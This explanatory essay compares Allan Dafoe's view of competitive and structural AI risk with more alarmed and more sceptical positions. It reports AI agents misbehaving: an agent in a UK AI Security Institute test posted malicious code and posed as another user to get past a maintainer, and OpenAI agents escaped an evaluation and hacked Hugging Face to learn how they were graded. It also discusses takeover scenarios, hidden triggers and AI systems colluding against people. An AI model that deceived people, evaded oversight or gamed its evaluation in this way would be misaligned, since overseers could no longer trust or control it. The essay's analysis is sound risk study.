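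The tests are meant to find the most a model can do. If even its best performance isn't dangerous, the company can treat it as safe in that respect. But a reassuring result can be wrong, because outsiders may discover a better way to use the model months later. Dafoe proposes releasing models in stages, starting with employees and a small group of testers. Even after the public gets access, the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so it can add safeguards if a new danger appears.

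Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, because people will have saved copies. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that open weights are very useful to scientists and developers, but that publishing them also gives the model to every potential bad actor. A company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to see open weights as risky, but publishing them is still irreversible.

### What a model test cannot show

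Dafoe thinks tests like these can't reveal structural risk, and he illustrates this with railways. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War because the country that mobilised first gained a large advantage, and mobilisation timetables were very hard to stop once troops were moving. Others disagree about how much this mattered. Either way, the danger came from how generals and governments would use the railways, so nobody could have discovered it by examining the rails and trains.

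DeepMind could test whether a model can detect a submarine in sonar data, but the test wouldn't show whether a rival government would panic on hearing the result. The test might still give useful advance warning of such a danger. Dafoe concludes that governments have to deal with structural risks, through international agreements where the risks cross borders.

His employer, DeepMind, divides the work in much the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote with many others, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It calls structural risks "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach, but says that much of its technical work will also be relevant to them.

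Google DeepMind's safety rules have a similar focus. The company published its *Frontier Safety Framework* under its own name, but Dafoe has said that his team's work led to it. Version 3.1 (2026), the newest on the framework's web page in July 2026, sets capability thresholds for misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), AI research and misalignment. The framework has no threshold for structural risk, which it mentions as something that a model skilled at AI research could make worse.

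A race could affect one of the rules in Google DeepMind's framework. When the company decides whether a model that could enable misuse is safe enough to release, it can consider what rivals have already made public. If other models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That reasoning may be right in each case, but if every company followed it, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of the framework's protections will work for society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

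### Is structural risk a separate category?

The Uber crash shows why the boundaries are hard to draw, because it was an accident but competitive pressure contributed to it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective that people can apply to any risk. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, though one can ask how much better incentives would reduce a particular danger. One of its authors later went further in a comment, calling the three-way division an unnecessary abstraction. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or bad incentives, and often because of all three.

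The AI researcher David Krueger, by contrast, would keep the structural idea but drop the labels "accident" and "misuse". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he objects that "accident" makes a foreseeable disaster sound like bad luck. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Shah's point matters for Dafoe because critics already accuse theories like his of giving companies an excuse. But the choice of label doesn't determine who is responsible. Uber's engineers chose to disable the brake, and their managers created the pressure to do it.

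In 2025, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that structural risk is "not an exclusive category" and concerns the upstream conditions that make accidents and misuse more or less likely. This accounts for the overlap between the categories but makes the concept less precise, since almost every accident has some incentive behind it. The concept is most useful when changing the incentives would prevent more harm than replacing the people involved.

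*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treated competition as a separate risk. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts gave "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest among 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions.

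With cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. This could mean that the experts think races are easier to prevent than other risks, but Saeri and colleagues warn that high estimates also have more room to fall. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. If a company rushed out a model that then helped someone build a weapon, the harm could count under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons, so the 16.6% can't simply be added to the estimates for other risks.

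## How does his position compare with more alarmed and more sceptical ones?

Some people who share Dafoe's worry about extinction think AI development has to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, are the best known. Paul Christiano, a researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants at least a pause. Others think the worry is misplaced. They include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, which also employs Dafoe.

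| | How likely is catastrophe? | Main cause | Should development stop? | What would reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Misaligned AI | Yes, worldwide | A halt led by the US and China |
| Christiano | About a 10% risk of AI takeover within a year | AI that learns to score well rather than to help | Pause work on training algorithms | Better security and slower development |
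| Dafoe | Gives no figure | Competition, along with accidents and misuse | Did not call for it in 2025 | Coordination, safety research, staged release |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Give no figure | Specific dangers such as cyberattacks, and careless companies | No | Control of AI agents, liability, resilience |
| Agüera y Arcas and co-authors | Extinction "extremely unlikely" | Misuse and flawed AI | No | Work on present harms |

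### Extinction, takeover and war

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. This forecast is conditional on someone building such a system, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate of the risk over the next year or decade.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team quote the claim and give some of the reasoning behind it. They explain that an AI system's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by a training process, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Today's models sometimes lie to users and cheat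 on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The harder problems may appear only when a system is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

This explains why nobody can promise that a superintelligence would have good goals. It gives weaker support to the claim that those goals would lead it to kill everyone. But Scher and colleagues don't need to be certain of that claim to argue for a halt, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

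They also accept several of the dangers that concern Dafoe, such as AI that gives a government a reason to strike first. But they think humanity would probably survive these, whereas a takeover by misaligned AI would be permanent. Dafoe would dispute part of this, since he thinks competition could also cause permanent losses, through value erosion or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

Christiano's warning is more specific about time. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Dafoe uses as an example of safety work that the market might have produced anyway. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano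 called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano thought many people would probably die. A permanent takeover would count as existential even if nobody died.

A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He would put it significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. These figures are all personal judgements, and they don't contradict one another because they assume different speeds of development. One of his reasons was that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

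He and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, trace the danger to training that rewards a system for high scores, which isn't the same as wanting to help. Christiano's main example, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent posed as another user to make the request look reasonable. The case shows that an agent may deceive people who obstruct its task, but not whether a more capable one would try to seize lasting power.

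In Dafoe's typical catastrophe, people use AI systems they control against each other, while in Christiano's, people lose control of the systems. Human rivalry still matters in Christiano's version. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him saying that an AI system resisting control could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If so, the coordination Dafoe wants would help prevent a takeover as well as a war.

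### Should AI learn to cooperate early?

These different fears lead to different views about what AI should learn first. Cooperative skill is the ability to find and keep mutually beneficial agreements, which is different from being kind or generous. A lawyer who negotiates a good settlement has this skill, even if she dislikes the other side.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared two routes to AGI. He prefers the one where AI becomes very good at cooperation while it is still fairly weak at physics and materials science, over the one where it becomes superhuman at materials science but remains an amateur at cooperation. This is because he expects rapid technical progress to cause disruptions faster than people can adapt, and he wants better ways of settling conflicts before that happens.

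Two parties could, for example, each give an AI system their private priorities and let the systems negotiate in a sealed environment that releases only a proposed deal or the news that there is none. Neither side would have to reveal information that the other could exploit. Dafoe also mentions DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree about policy. He said it wrote better statements than the people employed to do the same job. That is encouraging, but the task is very different from bargaining between nuclear powers.

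According to Dafoe, Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for the opposite order, saying that people could more easily manage a socially and strategically simple system, which might deliver medical and economic advances without being able to outwit its overseers. Dafoe added that he couldn't speak for them. He describes Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher on advanced AI, as agreeing that AGI systems must be able to cooperate but expecting that skill to develop as a by-product of general ability.

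If AI agents will learn to cooperate anyway, special effort on cooperation may be wasted. Wiblin similarly objected that companies won't want to sell an agent that can't cooperate, because it will be bad at its job. Dafoe replied that the same objection applies to safety research, which he still thinks is worth funding early.

He also doubts that AI systems will cooperate easily with each other. People can often guess one another's aims because they share a biology and much of a culture. An AI system's goals might be very strange, and a hidden trigger could reverse its behaviour after it had passed every inspection. Dafoe credits Shulman with the most compelling answer he has heard, in which two rival AI systems jointly build a third, each verifies that it isn't secretly biased, and both let it make the decisions. But verifying the third system would require a way to detect hidden triggers,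 which is the problem Dafoe had just raised.

Better cooperation could also help AI systems work together against people. Dafoe accepts that this is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of the research. He replies that investigating it should be at the top of the agenda, and that global coordination matters so much that the bet is still worth making. This will convince people who fear human conflict about as much as AI takeover far more than people who share Yudkowsky's fears. His team at DeepMind also tests for persuasion as a dangerous capability, which is slightly awkward because good negotiators and good manipulators both have to work out what other people want and communicate with them.

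### Stopping, pausing or staying ahead

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, and it could last for decades.

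This proposal helps with the problem Dafoe raised of checking compliance with treaties. The most advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make, so inspectors could count them. A halt would also have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They concede that inspections could leak secrets and that the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule, a danger Dafoe also sees in too much central power, but they think the present course is worse in that respect. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

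Christiano's proposal is narrower. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a company later slowed down because its AI was becoming dangerous, a rival that had stolen its algorithms could carry on. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought fixing security would take at least months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people share his view.

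In the 2025 interview, Dafoe described a different strategy, which depends on responsible developers staying ahead. The cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold every two years, so a model that cost $100 million would cost $10 million two years later. Careless or hostile groups would therefore get powerful AI, but only after a delay. Responsible developers could use their newer models to defend against the older ones, which he called "the win condition". He acknowledged that some attacks are very hard to defend against, especially biological ones, because a weapon could do great damage before a vaccine became widely available.

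Theft would undermine this plan, since a thief gets the newest model without waiting two years. A halt that bound only the careful developers would also undermine it. The plan also assumes that those developers can control their best models. Christiano doubts this, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Dafoe spoke before the AI agents of 2026 broke out of their tests, and he may have become more worried since.

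### The public's consent and the company's interest

Pause AI, a campaign group, wants to halt the development of the most powerful models. Wiblin told Dafoe that the group objects that companies haven't consulted the public nearly enough, given the risk to everyone's lives. People in countries that build no frontier AI have even less say. At a minimum, the campaigners would want Congress or Parliament to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

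Dafoe answered partly with ideas for improving governance, including a proposal from the 1960s or 1970s for citizens' juries, which would pay a representative group to learn about a technology and advise on its use. He pointed to the press, non-profits, regulators and government AI safety institutes, and denied that companies were proceeding "without any kind of democratic involvement". He also said it was important for Pause AI to find productive ways to engage in the democratic process.

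People can take part in a debate without having the power to refuse. Dafoe named no institution that could forbid a company to train a model, and a citizens' jury could spend months deliberating while the company trained its next model. He also said little about people overseas, and much of his answer concerned jobs and medical benefits, although the complaint was about a risk of death. In his defence, the campaigners' demand is unusual, because democracies rarely vote before a company develops a new technology. But many do require a licence before anyone can build a nuclear power station or sell a new drug.

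Wiblin observed that AI companies say they want regulation but hadn't lobbied for any particular law that would seriously restrict them. Dafoe thought this was too stark. Google had made safety commitments to the White House, and he was impressed by how thoroughly its staff had followed up on them. It was also helping to develop a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. However, the White House commitments were voluntary, and Google's involvement in writing the code could weaken it.

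An obvious objection is that Dafoe, as an employee of Google DeepMind, has an interest in continued development. He says he works there to advise from inside and to support leaders who are competent as well as concerned about safety, because "clumsy hands" can cause a bad outcome even when intentions are good. That is a good reason to join the most responsible company if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, but it will be less persuasive to someone who thinks the companies could still stop.

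The objection doesn't show that he is wrong, and his concern about existential risk predates the job. Working at an AI company also doesn't always keep people quiet. Christiano is on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and he has publicly said that such companies should pause, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Speaking out may also be easier for a board member than for an executive who works inside the company every day.

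### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over a similar length of time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect the transformation of the economy to take decades because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps that each take time. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they don't try to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

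Dafoe agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption can lag behind ability, since an AI system may be able to do a task but not be worth the cost of fitting into a business. But he takes general intelligence much more seriously than they do. He notes that the best model for writing emails has often also been the best for history or poetry, apparently because learning one subject helps with others. That could change if smaller, specialised models become better value. He also thinks governments should prepare for possible rapid change, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely enough to leave aside.

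AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the alarmed side, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that the speed of progress is strictly limited. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano are evidence about the limits on progress, but they provide little evidence about how soon hospitals or factories will reorganise around AI.

The incidents of 2026 tested the normal-technology view more directly. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, and underestimated how quickly AI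 could improve at hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan still see these incidents mainly as failures of security. Known control methods, which limit what an agent can do whatever its goals are, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want to make companies liable for what their agents do and to set standards for how AI companies are run. They also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. Christiano thinks such events are what one might expect shortly before something much worse. Attacks that did limited harm are consistent with both views, and the important question is whether control methods will improve as fast as the agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that they will, provided that companies and governments invest in them.

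Their view here is close to Dafoe's. His hypothetical world with 90% of alignment solved also depends on keeping imperfect systems within safe limits. They could have foreseen the mistake they admit to from his theory, because he expects competitors to skip precautions that slow them down. But negligence could explain the missing safeguards at OpenAI just as well as competition.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object more specifically to the focus on extinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), a response to the one-sentence statement that Dafoe had signed. They thought extinction by a rogue AI possible but extremely unlikely. They argued that AI needs people to supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from the mines to the power stations. Building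 such an economy would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

They also argue that attention is limited. Humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, although one could destroy it, because other problems are more pressing. They do support some research on extinction from AI, but don't want to give that risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They compare concern about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Dafoe's portfolio argument isn't quite the same, because it doesn't work for tiny probabilities. So the disagreement depends on how probable the catastrophe is.

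Dafoe's theory of competition is a serious challenge to Richards and colleagues' idea of checkpoints. A government might recognise that automating its weapons factories was dangerous and do it anyway because a rival was doing the same. A takeover could also leave people alive and working at the power stations. The two sides are closer on military AI. Richards and colleagues warn that even a fairly stupid system could kill millions of people if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

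Google employs both Agüera y Arcas and Dafoe, so its interests alone can't explain what either man thinks about extinction, though they might help explain why neither has asked the company to stop.

### Is AGI inevitable?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, and other critics think it does political harm. These critics argue that when experts talk as though AGI is bound to arrive in a particular form, citizens lose the chance to imagine a different technology or to refuse this one. Dafoe replies, as he does to the social constructivists, that reformers need a realistic view of what they can change.

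Dafoe thinks people may be able to influence what kind of AGI arrives and which abilities it gains first, and his work on cooperative skill is an attempt to do this. He is more doubtful that people could choose a wholly different path, because someone would have to find two workable technologies and correctly predict the long-term effects of both.

The reply is sensible, but it depends on judging correctly what can't be changed, and mistakes about this can be self-fulfilling. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. If several developers reason this way, each makes the others' belief more accurate. Christiano, by contrast, told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Two companies couldn't hold back the rest of the world for long,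 but they might gain enough time to fix their security.
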